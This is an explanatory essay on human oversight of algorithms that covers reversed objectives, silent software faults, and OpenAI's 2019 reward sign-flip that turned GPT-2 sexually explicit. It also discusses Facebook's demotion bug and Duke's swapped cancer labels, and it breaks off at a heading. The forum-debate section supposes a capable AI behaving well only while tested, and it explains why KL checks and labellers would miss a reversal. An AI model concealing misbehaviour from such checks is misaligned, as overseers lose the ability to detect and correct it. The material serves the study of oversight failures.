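# Human supervision of algorithms: reversed objectives, unnoticed failures and errors that repeat across cases

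## How an algorithm can be pointed the wrong way, and what supervisors are asked to do

Human supervision of algorithms, or human oversight, is any arrangement in which people check, override, monitor or stop a computer system that makes or recommends decisions. An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. It may be a fixed rule that someone wrote or a model, which is a program whose internal settings come from training on data. Governments use such systems in law enforcement and to distribute benefits, and hospitals use them to spot brain haemorrhages and to suggest which patients need more help to stay out of hospital (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). *Humans in the Loop*, the paper that describes these uses, cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions.

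Supervisors have a much harder time with a program that does the wrong job well than with one that stops working. The program sorts and ranks exactly as its makers built it to, but produces a result they did not want. Because a single algorithm may decide thousands of cases, the same mistake can affect everyone whose case meets the same conditions.

### Objectives, rewards and losses

An objective is the quantity that an algorithm's makers build or train it to raise or lower. A route planner, for example, lowers driving time, and a system that places adverts raises the expected number of clicks. *Gradient-Based Optimization*, a section of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, defines optimisation as making a function f(x) as small or as large as possible by altering x, and calls f the "objective function". Engineers also call it a loss, a cost or an error when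 they want it to be small, and usually a reward or a score when they want it to be large.

The same method can minimise or maximise, because the x that gives the largest f(x) also gives the smallest −f(x). For example, if three options have rewards of 2, 7 and 4, a minus sign turns these into −2, −7 and −4, and the smallest is −7, which belongs to the best option. Engineers can therefore write a program that only minimises and add a minus sign when they want a maximum. In *Want to maximise a function*, a thread on the user forum of the software library PyTorch, Frank advises, "To maximize, you just flip the sign." PyTorch also has a setting called "maximize", which is off by default. If the user forgets both the minus sign and the setting, the program returns the option worth 2, the worst of the three, even though every step of its arithmetic is correct.

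By contrast, another library, scikit-learn, has tools for comparing models that keep the version with the highest score, so a measure for which low is good must have its sign changed first. According to the documentation page for this step, *sklearn.metrics.make_scorer*, the "greater_is_better" setting controls this change, and the default is that high is good. If a user supplies an error measure and leaves the default unchanged, the tools will select the model with the largest error.

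Even a deliberate change of sign can confuse people. In *MSE is negative when returned by cross_val_score*, a long public thread about scikit-learn, a user reported that the library returned a negative mean squared error and at first concluded that the function was broken. The developers had flipped the sign on purpose. They argued over whether to flip it back before showing it to users, and eventually agreed to put "neg" in the score's name. The user noticed the sign because mean squared error is an average of squared numbers, which cannot be negative. A flipped sign is harder to notice in many other scores, such as R², a common measure of how well a model fits its data, which can be positive or negative, as another participant pointed out.

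### Five applicants and a reversed list

Suppose an office scores five scholarship applicants from 1 to 5, with 5 for the strongest, and gives scholarships to the two with the highest scores. Then someone reverses the scale, so each score becomes 6 minus the correct score.

| Applicant | Intended score | Reversed score | Intended result | Result after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (strongest) | 5 | 1 | place | refusal |
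| B | 4 | 2 | place | refusal |
| C | 3 | 3 | refusal | refusal |
| D | 2 | 4 | refusal | place |
| E (weakest) | 1 | 5 | refusal | place |

Like the correct list, the reversed list has five names with five different scores between 1 and 5, an average score of 3, and two resulting offers. An official who checked only applicant C would find the right score and result. To find the fault, someone has to read A's or E's application and compare it with the score.

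The effect of the reversal also depends on the scoring being good. An office that picked two applicants at random would give a place to at least one of the two strongest 70% of the time. The reversed list never does, because the system correctly separates strong applicants from weak ones and the office then selects the weak ones.

### Three faults that point a system the wrong way

A reversed objective is one whose sign is wrong. In the example, the scores would be correct, with 5 for A, but the selection program would look for the two people with the lowest total score and pick D and E. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training systems by trial and error, lists this among common bugs. It gives the symptom as a policy, the rule the system uses to choose what to do, that gets worse while the loss goes down. Engineers hope to see the loss fall during training, so this symptom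 can be misleading. *muPRL* (2024), which sorts real faults in reinforcement-learning programs into types, has a separate category for faults in the reward function. Neither work shows how often a wrong sign reaches a system in use.

When a scale is reversed, the objective may be correct and the error may lie in how someone reads a number. For example, one department gives its best applicant a 1, but another department's software treats 5 as the best score. Both the scoring and the software work as their makers intended. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a similar fault, in which a program outputs valid numbers but its environment misinterprets their range, rather than their direction. If staff label training examples on a reversed scale, the model trained on them also ends up with a reversed objective.

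A reversed ranking is easier to repair than a model trained with the wrong sign. The office can still use its list of five by reading it from the bottom, since a perfectly reversed ranking holds the same information as the correct one. A model trained with the wrong sign has learned bad behaviour, so its makers have to train it again or go back to an earlier copy. The damage can also be greater when a system produces new output, because it is no longer limited to choosing the worst of five existing applicants. OpenAI's researchers found this with a language model in 2019.

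A wrong proxy is a poor choice of what to measure. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people care about, as when the cost of a patient's care stands in for the patient's need. If the scholarship office scored applicants by the length of their essays, the sign would be right and everyone would read the scale correctly, but the office would be rewarding length. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Inverse Reward Design* how such a choice can survive testing. Designers make sure that the reward leads to good behaviour in the training situations they have in mind. Later the system meets a new situation, such as terrain that nobody thought of, and maximising the same reward leads to behaviour nobody wanted.

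Even a small flaw in a proxy can have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple model in which a system can stay at a useful intermediate step or go on to the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but then keeps the system in an ordinary state for a very long time, which lowers its average reward. If the proxy also gives some credit for the intermediate step, so that a system that stays there collects M/20 on average, the best policy under that proxy is to stay there permanently. This example is constructed, so it shows that slight errors can have severe effects, but not that they usually do.

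In nearly all machine learning, the measure being optimised differs somewhat from the aim. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* distinguishes the objective that training minimises from a model's error on new cases, and plots a curve for each. The lowest points of the two curves are close together but not in the same place. A wrong proxy differs from a reversed objective in how much of the output is right. Strong applications sometimes have long essays, so a list ranked by essay length will include some deserving people, and a reviewer who samples it may be satisfied. A reversed list is most wrong at the top and bottom, where a single careful comparison would expose the error.

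### Crashes and silent faults

Engineers had terms for visible and invisible failures well before the current wave of AI. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis et al. (2004) distinguish content failures, in which a system delivers wrong information, from halts, in which service stops, and erratic failures, such as babbling. They call a failure "signaled" if a checking mechanism detects it and raises a warning, and "unsignaled" otherwise. A reversed list is an unsignaled content failure. It may also be a "consistent" failure, which looks the same to all users, so two officials who compare their screens will find that they match.

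They also say that a system can comply fully with its written specification and still deliver something its users cannot accept, and that people may recognise this only once they see the consequences. One example is a program that correctly follows a written rule with the wrong sign in it.

Silent faults are well documented in the software engineers use to build models. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, read 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a part of the TensorFlow library, and confirmed 77 reproducible faults that caused wrong behaviour without a crash, freeze or error message. One user found such a fault by measuring a small model's accuracy before saving it and again after immediately reloading it. Accuracy had fallen from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing between two equally common answers. The 77 include only the silent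 faults that somebody noticed and reported.

In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched for unreported faults and found 31 silent ones in PyTorch, 74% of which had been there for more than three years. A common test, which runs the same calculation on two kinds of processor and compares the answers, could not have caught 96% of them. Zhang and colleagues explain that a crash is recognisable in any program, but to recognise a wrong output the tester needs a standard for the right one, and that standard differs from case to case. This problem extends well outside their field. Most of these bugs had nothing to do with signs, but they show that widely used software can give wrong answers for years without anyone finding the cause. Andrej Karpathy gives people who train models the same warning in his guide *A Recipe for Training Neural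 Networks*, where he writes that a badly configured network raises an error "only if you're lucky".

### Noise and systematic error

A bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy has a systematic error, or bias, while one that gives a different reading each time you step on it is noisy. Collins takes this comparison from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. In decision-making, noise is variation in people's decisions on cases they ought to decide alike, and a systematic error recurs in the same direction whenever the same conditions hold.

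Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, imagine teams of friends at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster around the bull's-eye. Another's cluster just as tightly but off to one side, perhaps because the rifle has a bent sight. A third team's shots are scattered. From the back of the targets, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not, the scattered team is still easy to identify, but nobody can tell the accurate team from the one that missed to one side.

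Organisations often do not know the right answer in each case, but they can still measure disagreement. Kahneman and colleagues report a study of American asylum cases, allotted to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. A gap like that is a reason to investigate, even for someone who does not know the proper rate. Replacing all the judges with one algorithm would remove the gap, since an algorithm given the same inputs should produce the same outputs, which is why Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* recommends algorithms as one remedy for noise. This makes decisions fairer between similar applicants. But if the algorithm's scale is reversed, it treats similar applicants alike and wrongly, without the disagreement that might have prompted an inquiry. Its errors also add up because they are all in one direction, whereas scattered errors tend to offset one another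 over many cases.

### Four forms of oversight

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several jobs. Crootof and colleagues define it as a person involved in one particular algorithmic decision. A human "on the loop" oversees the process instead, and a system "off the loop" runs without either. They also list nine kinds of role that lawmakers may want the person to fill, and only one includes correcting errors. Others include taking responsibility, protecting the dignity of the people affected and slowing the process down. Someone hired for one of those purposes may lack both the time and the information to find a fault.

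The European Union's AI Act is more specific about systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in a particular situation, and stop the system safely. In practice, these abilities belong to four forms of oversight, and a reversed objective or scale would look different to the overseer in each.

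In single-case review, a person examines one output before or after it takes effect. To catch a reversal, the reviewer must see the case as well as its score, know which end of the scale is good, and look at cases near the top or bottom. For remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify each match separately. A second reviewer helps with lapses of attention, but much less if both have learned the same wrong reading of the scale. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) points out that engineers can extend one algorithm to millions of decisions, while supervisors have to check decisions one at a time. In its simple economic model, checking is most valuable when the algorithm is often wrong, so an organisation that believes its algorithm is accurate has little reason to pay for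 many reviewers.

An official with the power to override can replace the algorithm's decision in one case, but only someone who has already seen the error and trusts their own judgement over the algorithm's output will do so. The AI Act calls the opposite tendency automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust in AI outputs. An official who reads A's application and grants the place corrects A's case, but B still has a refusal. Overrides point to a reversal only if somebody collects them and sees that they all move strong applicants up or weak ones down.

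Monitoring totals means watching counts, averages and rates over many cases. The obvious totals would not reveal the reversal in the example, because there are two offers and an average score of 3 with or without the fault. A monitor would need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the score, such as how the chosen students do in their first year, for enough people to see a pattern. Such information tends to come late. Robohub gives the example of YouTube, where the consequences of many earlier errors in matching adverts to videos became apparent only when brands noticed their adverts running alongside hate videos.

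Stopping the system is the only form of oversight that deals with all future cases at once. It requires evidence that the fault lies in the system rather than in a few unusual cases, someone with the authority to act on that evidence, and another way to make the decisions in the meantime. A reversed system produces its output on time and without error messages, so the evidence has to come from reviewers, a record of overrides or real-world results. Stopping the system also does not correct past decisions, so A and B would still be waiting for their places until someone went back through the old list.

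## The reversed reward in OpenAI's 2019 language-model experiment

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, using a reward based on people's judgments of its writing. While reorganising their code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. They slept while the model trained, and by the end it answered every opening, however innocent, with sexually explicit text.

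*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident in one paragraph under the heading "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior". It omits the faulty line of code but gives the full training formula, so a reader can work out what each possible sign error would produce and compare it with what happened.

### Learning from people's choices

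The team used a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 had learned to predict text from web pages, and for this task the team trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books. It then received excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote 24 more tokens for each.

There is no formula for cheerfulness, so the team paid people to judge it through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The labellers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The team used these choices to train a reward model, r, which scores any continuation. The predicted chance that a labeller picks a particular continuation is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four. If three continuations score 0 and the fourth scores −6, the predicted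 chance of a labeller picking the fourth is about 1 in 1,200. Training adjusts the scores to fit these chances to the labellers' actual choices as closely as possible.

The paper's formula for the reward model's loss is missing a minus sign. It defines the loss as the average logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the labellers' choices. Training is meant to reduce a loss, but this number rises as the reward model improves. The error appears to be confined to the paper, because the reward models did learn what labellers liked.

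In the last stage, GPT-2 writes continuations, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts GPT-2 so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The main runs used two million continuations. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose cheerful continuations labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. The same method can learn what people dislike from equally few comparisons.

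### The penalty that keeps the text natural

A model trained only to raise its score soon stops writing coherent English. The team showed this with an automatic scorer trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. The model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and text like this received an average score equivalent to 99.97% confidence that it was positive.

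To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model's writing. Let ρ(y|x) be the probability that the original model continues excerpt x with text y, and π(y|x) the probability that the model in training does so. Training then raises the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

If the trained model writes y more often than the original did, the ratio is above 1, its logarithm is positive and the model loses reward. β sets how much it loses. The average of this logarithm over the model's own writing is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

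KL is measured in nats. If a model writes only one kind of text, and the original model wrote that kind once in n attempts, the KL is at least the natural logarithm of n. For the cheerful task, the team aimed for 10 nats, and a program adjusted β during training to reach that figure. This target is large enough that a model could meet it while writing only a kind of text that the original produced once in 22,000 attempts.

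With the correct signs, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues also give:

π_opt(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The average of R equals −β times the KL between π and π_opt, plus a number that does not depend on π. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the average reward is highest when π equals π_opt. This means training multiplies the original model's probability of each text by a factor that grows with the text's score. Text that has zero probability under the original model keeps zero probability, whatever its score.

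### What each sign error would produce

The formula has two terms, and a bug could reverse either or both.

| Score term | Penalty term | What the best policy writes |
|---|---|---|
| r | intact | natural text that labellers like |
| −r | intact | natural text that labellers dislike |
| r | reversed | gibberish |
| −r | reversed | gibberish |

An example with made-up numbers shows how strong the effect in the second row can be. Suppose that for some excerpt the original model writes cheerful text 30% of the time, neutral text 69.9% and sexually explicit text 0.1%. The reward model scores these 1, 0 and −6, and β is 0.5. The correct objective multiplies each probability by e to the power of twice the text's score and scales the results to add up to 100%. With −r, the exponents change sign.

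| Kind of text | Before training | Score | Trained with r | Trained with −r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 30% | 1 | 76% | 0.02% |
| Neutral | 69.9% | 0 | 24% | 0.4% |
| Explicit | 0.1% | −6 | about 2 in a billion | 99.5% |

Explicit text gets a very low score, so the correct objective almost eliminates it. When the objective is reversed, the same score multiplies the text's probability by e^12, or about 163,000, which is far more than enough to offset its rarity.

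The result also depends on β, the weight of the penalty. With the reversed reward, explicit text makes up a third of the output at β = 1 but only about 2% at β = 2. A heavier penalty would have limited the damage, but it would also have made training with the correct reward less effective. At β = 2, the correctly trained model writes cheerful text only 41% of the time.

If a bug reverses both terms, the model is rewarded for moving away from natural text. Suppose the example also has a fourth continuation, a particular string of nonsense that scores 0 and has a probability of one in 10^50 under the original model. The best policy under the reversed reward always produces the single text with the largest value of −r − β log ρ. The explicit text, treated as one continuation, has a value of about 9.5, of which 6 comes from its bad score. The nonsense has a value of about 58, all from its improbability.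 There are roughly 10^113 possible strings of 24 tokens, and nearly all are nonsense, so a model rewarded for improbability will find nonsense long before it finds anything offensive.

The program that adjusted β could not have corrected such a run. When the KL was above its target, the program raised β by up to 2% at a time, and with the penalty reversed, a larger β would have increased the reward for drifting further.

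### Which error the team made

Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug flipped the sign of the reward and that "the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". If they mean the two terms as written in the formula, this is the case in the last row of the table of sign errors, and the model should have written gibberish. But they also write that the model was still regularising towards natural language and that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". That outcome matches a reversed reward (−r) with a working penalty.

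The two statements fit together if "the reward" means the whole of R, which the paper elsewhere calls the modified reward. Reversing R reverses both terms and gives the incoherent text that, as Ziegler and colleagues say, a flipped reward would usually produce. If the bug also reversed the penalty separately, the penalty changed sign twice and ended up correct, while r changed sign once:

−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

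Someone who posts as Writer, and who helped write the script of an explanatory video about the incident, suggests how one mistake could do this. A programmer may have deleted a minus sign in code that the program used twice, once for the penalty and once for the total. Writer says only that this is plausible and notes that OpenAI has never revealed the exact details.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter by repeating the run, because OpenAI released code only for a smaller model and for the simpler arrangement in which people finish labelling before GPT-2 starts to train. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, describes getting the released program to work again. Part of OpenAI's data had become corrupted or lost, so the engineers had to use similar data, and the old program would run on only one type of rented machine.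 They closely matched the original learning curves. They also suspected another bug, in how the program shuffles its data, but it had not stopped the program from training good models.

### Why the text was sexually explicit

The reversed model wrote sexually explicit text rather than sad stories because of the instructions given to labellers. The team wanted cheerful stories, and labellers were told to treat a continuation with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and to reject it even if its attitude was positive. This was a sensible rule for a model meant to write pleasant text, but it ranked explicit text below any ordinary sad text, and the reversed training rewarded the lowest-ranked text most.

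The rule about sexually explicit text was probably easier to follow than the rest of the task. When two labellers judged the same four continuations for cheerfulness, they picked the same one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even two of the researchers agreed only 62% of the time. It is usually much easier to tell whether a passage is sexually explicit. The reward model could therefore learn to give explicit text a low score from fairly consistent examples, while its examples of cheerfulness came from people who often disagreed.

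The instructions covered other offensive content too, and Ziegler and colleagues do not discuss why the model produced sexual text instead of, say, insults. The formula suggests one reason. If two kinds of text have equally low scores, reversed training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the kind the model already produced more often remains more common. A model trained on books may well have written more love scenes than insults to begin with.

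It is also unclear how labellers expressed disapproval in the faulty run. The paragraph about the bug describes instructions to give explicit text "very low ratings", but in the published experiments labellers picked the best of four. An earlier version of the project used ratings from 1 to 10, which the team dropped partly because good labellers used the scale differently and partly because their ratings drifted as the model's writing changed. The paper does not specify which version had the bug, though explicit text would have come last in both.

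"Maximally bad" therefore means only that the model produced text these labellers, following these instructions, would score as low as possible. It had no other information about what is bad.

### Why nobody stopped the run

The researchers were asleep, so they noticed the problem only once training had finished. The labellers probably saw it earlier. In some of the team's experiments, labellers judged the model's latest writing while it was still training, and OpenAI puts the usual delay at about 30 minutes. The team later suggested that a labeller could have stopped the faulty run, which implies that labellers were judging its output during training too.

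The labellers had no means of reporting what they saw. In the published set-up, the system that passed their work to OpenAI accepted only the number of the chosen continuation, so a labeller had to pick one even if all four were explicit. The answers went into the reward model, which the team's program retrained 19 times during such a run. According to Writer, this retraining made things worse, because each new judgment made the reward model better at predicting what people disliked, and the reversed training then produced more of it.

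With 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each, the labellers would also have read at most 20,000 texts, or 1% of the two million that the model wrote. That would have been enough to reveal this reversal, because by the end every sample was explicit, but they could have missed a reversal that affected only some kinds of story.

Common automatic checks would have missed the fault. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training models from human feedback, practitioners watch the KL during training because a very large value usually means a bug. That check is good at catching gibberish, but in the worked example the reversed model has a KL of about 6.8 nats, well within the 10 that the team allowed. If a program adjusts β to reach a fixed KL target, correct and reversed runs should both end up near that target.

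The scores would also have looked normal. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's program shifted and scaled the reward model's scores so that, on the original model's writing, they had an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Changing the sign of every score changes neither figure, just as reversing the scholarship scores left their average at 3.

A measurement the team already made could have exposed the bug. In runs with labelling during training, the program regularly put two continuations from the original model next to two from the model in training and recorded how often labellers preferred the new ones. In a healthy run that share should rise above half, and in the reversed run it should have fallen towards zero. If the faulty run collected these comparisons, a rule to halt training when the share fell far enough would have stopped the run while everyone slept, because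 the rule would have relied on people's direct comparisons rather than the reversed score.

Ziegler and colleagues propose a remedy that depends on people instead. Any labeller could halt a training run, much as Toyota's car workers pull an Andon cord to stop the assembly line when they see a defect. They did not build or test such a mechanism. The instructions led labellers to expect a few explicit passages, so seeing one would have given them no reason to stop the run. Someone would have had to notice that all the passages were explicit.

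*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also recommends alternating between labelling and training in large batches, for reasons other than the reversal. When both ran continuously, a bug in any part could break the whole system, and bad labels often went unnoticed until a run was over. Batches would not have prevented the reversal, but people would have read the model's new writing before the next round of training began.

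### Would anyone catch it in a more capable system?

The harm in 2019 was slight. One reader of Jai and Writer's *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the video script as posted on another forum, said it amounted to some annoyed content moderators. People on AI safety forums have since debated whether the same mistake could go unnoticed in a system far more capable than GPT-2, one that could do great damage or resist being switched off.

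Many participants think that developers would catch a reversed reward. A reversed sign is a well-known mistake, and developers can easily test for it by checking whether the system does the opposite of what they asked. The mistake should also show early in training, when the system is still too weak to do harm and has not had time to learn to deceive people. One participant, who had made this mistake many times, said that it usually produced a system that learned nothing. They put the chance that such a bug would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million.

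A related argument is that a reversed objective is extremely dangerous only if almost everything else is right, including the system's description of what people value and its training process. OpenAI had this combination in 2019 for a small task, with a good reward model, a working penalty and one wrong sign. Good engineering makes the combination more likely because it removes the other faults that would have made the system useless.

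Others reply that careful developers, automated tests and tools that check whether results make sense all let some errors through, and that over enough time they will sometimes all fail at once. They also point out that a sign can change after a system has passed its tests. For example, a programmer might reverse the meaning of a yes-or-no setting in a database without updating every program that reads it, causing a system that is still learning to push its target the wrong way. Developers also do not always have long to react. One participant recalled that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, trained in about two hours. Computing time is also expensive, which gives developers a reason to keep long runs going overnight.

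Much of the disagreement is about whether a system becomes capable before or after it gets the wrong goal. If it starts with no abilities and learns everything under a reversed objective, its early behaviour should show that something is wrong. If it is already capable when the objective is reversed, there may be no weak stage to observe, and some participants worry that it would behave well for as long as it was being tested. Less concerned participants doubt that anyone will build powerful AI by adding a goal to a finished system.

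GPT-2 could already write fluent English before it was trained on the reversed reward, so training only had to redirect an existing ability, and the resulting model was far from useless. Developers still train language models in roughly this order, first for general ability and then on people's preferences, which weakens the argument that a reversed system would probably fail to learn. But GPT-2 did not conceal its behaviour, and the researchers recognised the fault once they looked.

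Participants also disagree about what to do. Some think prevention would take little effort, because an extra hour or so spent reading the code would have prevented the 2019 bug. Others expect sign errors to happen again without much effect, and fear that warnings about them would lead machine-learning researchers to dismiss concerns about AI risk altogether. The probabilities people quote for a catastrophe of this kind, from about one in 3,000 to less than one in a million, are personal guesses. The 2019 incident shows that a reversed reward can persist through a whole training run at a leading company, but a single incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

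### Objectives that are less dangerous to reverse

Two years before the incident, *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) suggested designing powerful AI so that a reversed sign would do less damage. Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" for an outcome worse than the quick death of everyone. Suppose developers managed to write down V, a complete and exact measure of what people value, and built a system to maximise it. A system that maximises −V would be almost the same program but would aim for the worst outcome people can imagine. Yudkowsky's principle is that an AI's design should not be so close to the design of such a system.

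An obvious precaution is to add a term, W, to the objective that gives the lowest possible value to a harmless decoy, such as a sheet of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If the sign flips, the system fills the universe with these sheets, which would still destroy everything but would be no worse than other ways of doing so. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail in a system that can design its own successor. Such a system would see that the only reason anyone has to make the sheets is that they are the worst possible outcome under its objective. It would remove that danger by leaving W out of its successor, which would also remove the decoy. He considers using a more ordinary event that would happen now and then anyway, but W would then need careful weighting so that the system did not spend all its effort on preventing that event.

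Yudkowsky prefers to leave the worst outcomes out of the objective. An early system could have a limited task and avoid all large effects on the world except those its operators had approved. It would then avoid terrible effects without needing a description of the worst ones, so reversing its objective would not point it towards them. The reversed system might still kill everyone. Yudkowsky accepts that anything powerful enough to save the world is close to something that could destroy it, much as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. For ordinary disasters, he sees little alternative to preventing the errors that cause them. Far fewer objectives lead to outcomes worse than death, so he thinks designers can stay well away from those.

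Yudkowsky's advice rules out early systems whose goal is to learn everything that people value, because a system that can identify the best outcomes can also identify the worst. He also suggests that labellers give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label, so that the system never learns to tell them apart. He adds that the system might still work out the difference in some other way.

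OpenAI's instructions to its labellers did the reverse, on a very small scale, by marking one kind of text as worse than the rest. Suppose that in the worked example, explicit text and all other unwelcome text share the lowest possible score, −1. With the reward reversed and β at 0.5, the model writes explicit text about 1% of the time instead of 99.5%, and most of its output is neutral. With the correct sign, explicit text appears in about one in 21,500 continuations, up from about 2 in a billion. Lowering the score for the worst text makes a correctly trained model produce it less often and a reversed one produce it more often, so the right choice depends on how often the sign gets reversed by mistake.

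## Other reversals on record, in social media, medicine and research

OpenAI's researchers recognised their reversed reward as soon as they looked at the text, because it was obviously not cheerful stories. Four other reversals, at a social network, in a group of cancer trials and in two academic studies, went on for months or years. Their output looked ordinary, and in some cases it was what people expected.

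### Facebook's demoted posts

Facebook's News Feed, the ranked stream of posts that users scroll through, can move a post further down without deleting it. The company demotes posts that come close to breaking its rules, posts that its AI systems suspect but no person has reviewed yet, and posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. In 2021, according to an internal report that The Verge obtained (*A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months*, 2022), News Feed was distributing repeat offenders' posts instead of suppressing them, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

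The 30% figure covers less than much of the press coverage suggests. Facebook confirmed it only for accounts it classed as repeat misinformation offenders, and The Verge added a clarification on the evening of publication. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) and The Drum's *Facebook system designed to smother harmful misinformation actually spread it* (2022) apply the figure to harmful posts in general. For probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, the internal report described only a failure to demote them properly.

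A user would have had little chance of noticing the fault, because the feed still loaded and still mixed friends' posts with news, and nobody could compare it with the feed they would have had otherwise. Facebook's engineers noticed a sudden surge of misinformation in October 2021 because they could see totals, but they could not find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. Internal documents traced the fault to 2019, about two years before it had any noticeable effect.

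Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* repeats a mistake from the first version of The Verge's report by saying that Facebook classed the problem as a "severe" vulnerability. Facebook labelled it a level-one "SEV", which stands for "site event". The company keeps level zero for emergencies such as a global outage.

Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company Meta, confirmed the fault. He told The Verge that the company had detected "inconsistencies in downranking" on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. In a statement to Protocol, Meta said that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug. It argued that the fault affected very few views because most posts are not eligible for demotion, and that its other demotions, fact-checking labels and removals continued to work.

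According to the internal report, however, up to half of all News Feed views were exposed to the fault. Both claims could be true if the report counted every view that passed through the faulty ranking, while Meta counted only the views that the fault changed. For example, if the faulty code ranked 500 of every 1,000 views and 1% of posts qualified for demotion, only about five of the 1,000 views would have involved a wrongly ranked post. These numbers are invented, because Meta released none. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, complains that Osborne offered no data to support his claim, and asks how many posts the fault promoted and how many extra views they received.

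Outsiders could not work this out. Protocol points out that Meta had stopped new users from joining CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow what was popular on Facebook. Meta's regular reports on rule-breaking content would not have helped, because either the bug or Russia's invasion of Ukraine might have caused a rise in violent posts.

Meta also never published exactly how posts that Facebook had marked for demotion came to reach more people, and the fault may not have been a reversed sign. If demotion normally cuts an account's views by 23%, losing the demotion would raise them by about 30%, because 1 divided by 0.77 is about 1.3. The Verge's account suggests that the feed promoted the posts. Meta's word "inconsistencies" and the way the surges came and went fit better with a demotion that sometimes failed to apply.

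### Swapped labels in Duke University's cancer tests

In late 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They used a public panel of 60 types of laboratory-grown cancer cell. Other scientists had already measured how each type responded to each drug. For each drug, the Duke team chose the most sensitive and the most resistant cells and looked for the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They then trained a model to classify a patient's tumour as sensitive or resistant. If someone swaps these two labels, the model recommends the drug for the patients least likely to benefit.

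Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to assess it. The published description was too vague for them to repeat the work, so they had to infer from the data what the Duke team had done. They reported their findings in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009).

Their first clue was a mismatch in the totals for doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy drug. The Duke team had tested their predictor on samples from 122 leukaemia patients, and counted 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The public data they cited as their source listed 94 patients as sensitive to a closely related drug and 28 as resistant. When Baggerly and Coombes suggested that the labels were reversed, Potti and Nevins replied in print that the labels were accurate. The statisticians later matched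 the unnamed columns in Duke's training data to the public cell measurements. In the "sensitive" group they found a cell line called NCI/ADR-RES. "ADR-RES" is short for "adriamycin resistant", and Adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

Only 84 of the 122 samples in Duke's test data were distinct, and one of them appeared four times, labeled once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The team published a second correction and a new list, but 6 of the 80 distinct samples on it still had both labels.

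The labels for pemetrexed, a drug used in one of Duke's lung cancer trials, were also reversed. Baggerly and Coombes then compared twelve sources on ten drugs, including published figures, gene lists and files from Duke's website. For every drug that they could check more than once, the labels switched direction between sources at least once. They note that this mistake is easy to make when a program codes the two groups as 0 and 1 instead of naming them.

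Each patient's prediction would have looked normal to a doctor. Baggerly and Coombes point out that researchers testing a single marker often know from experience that a high value is a bad sign. Nobody has that intuition about a score calculated from fifty genes, so people have to trust that the code is right.

### How the labels reached patients

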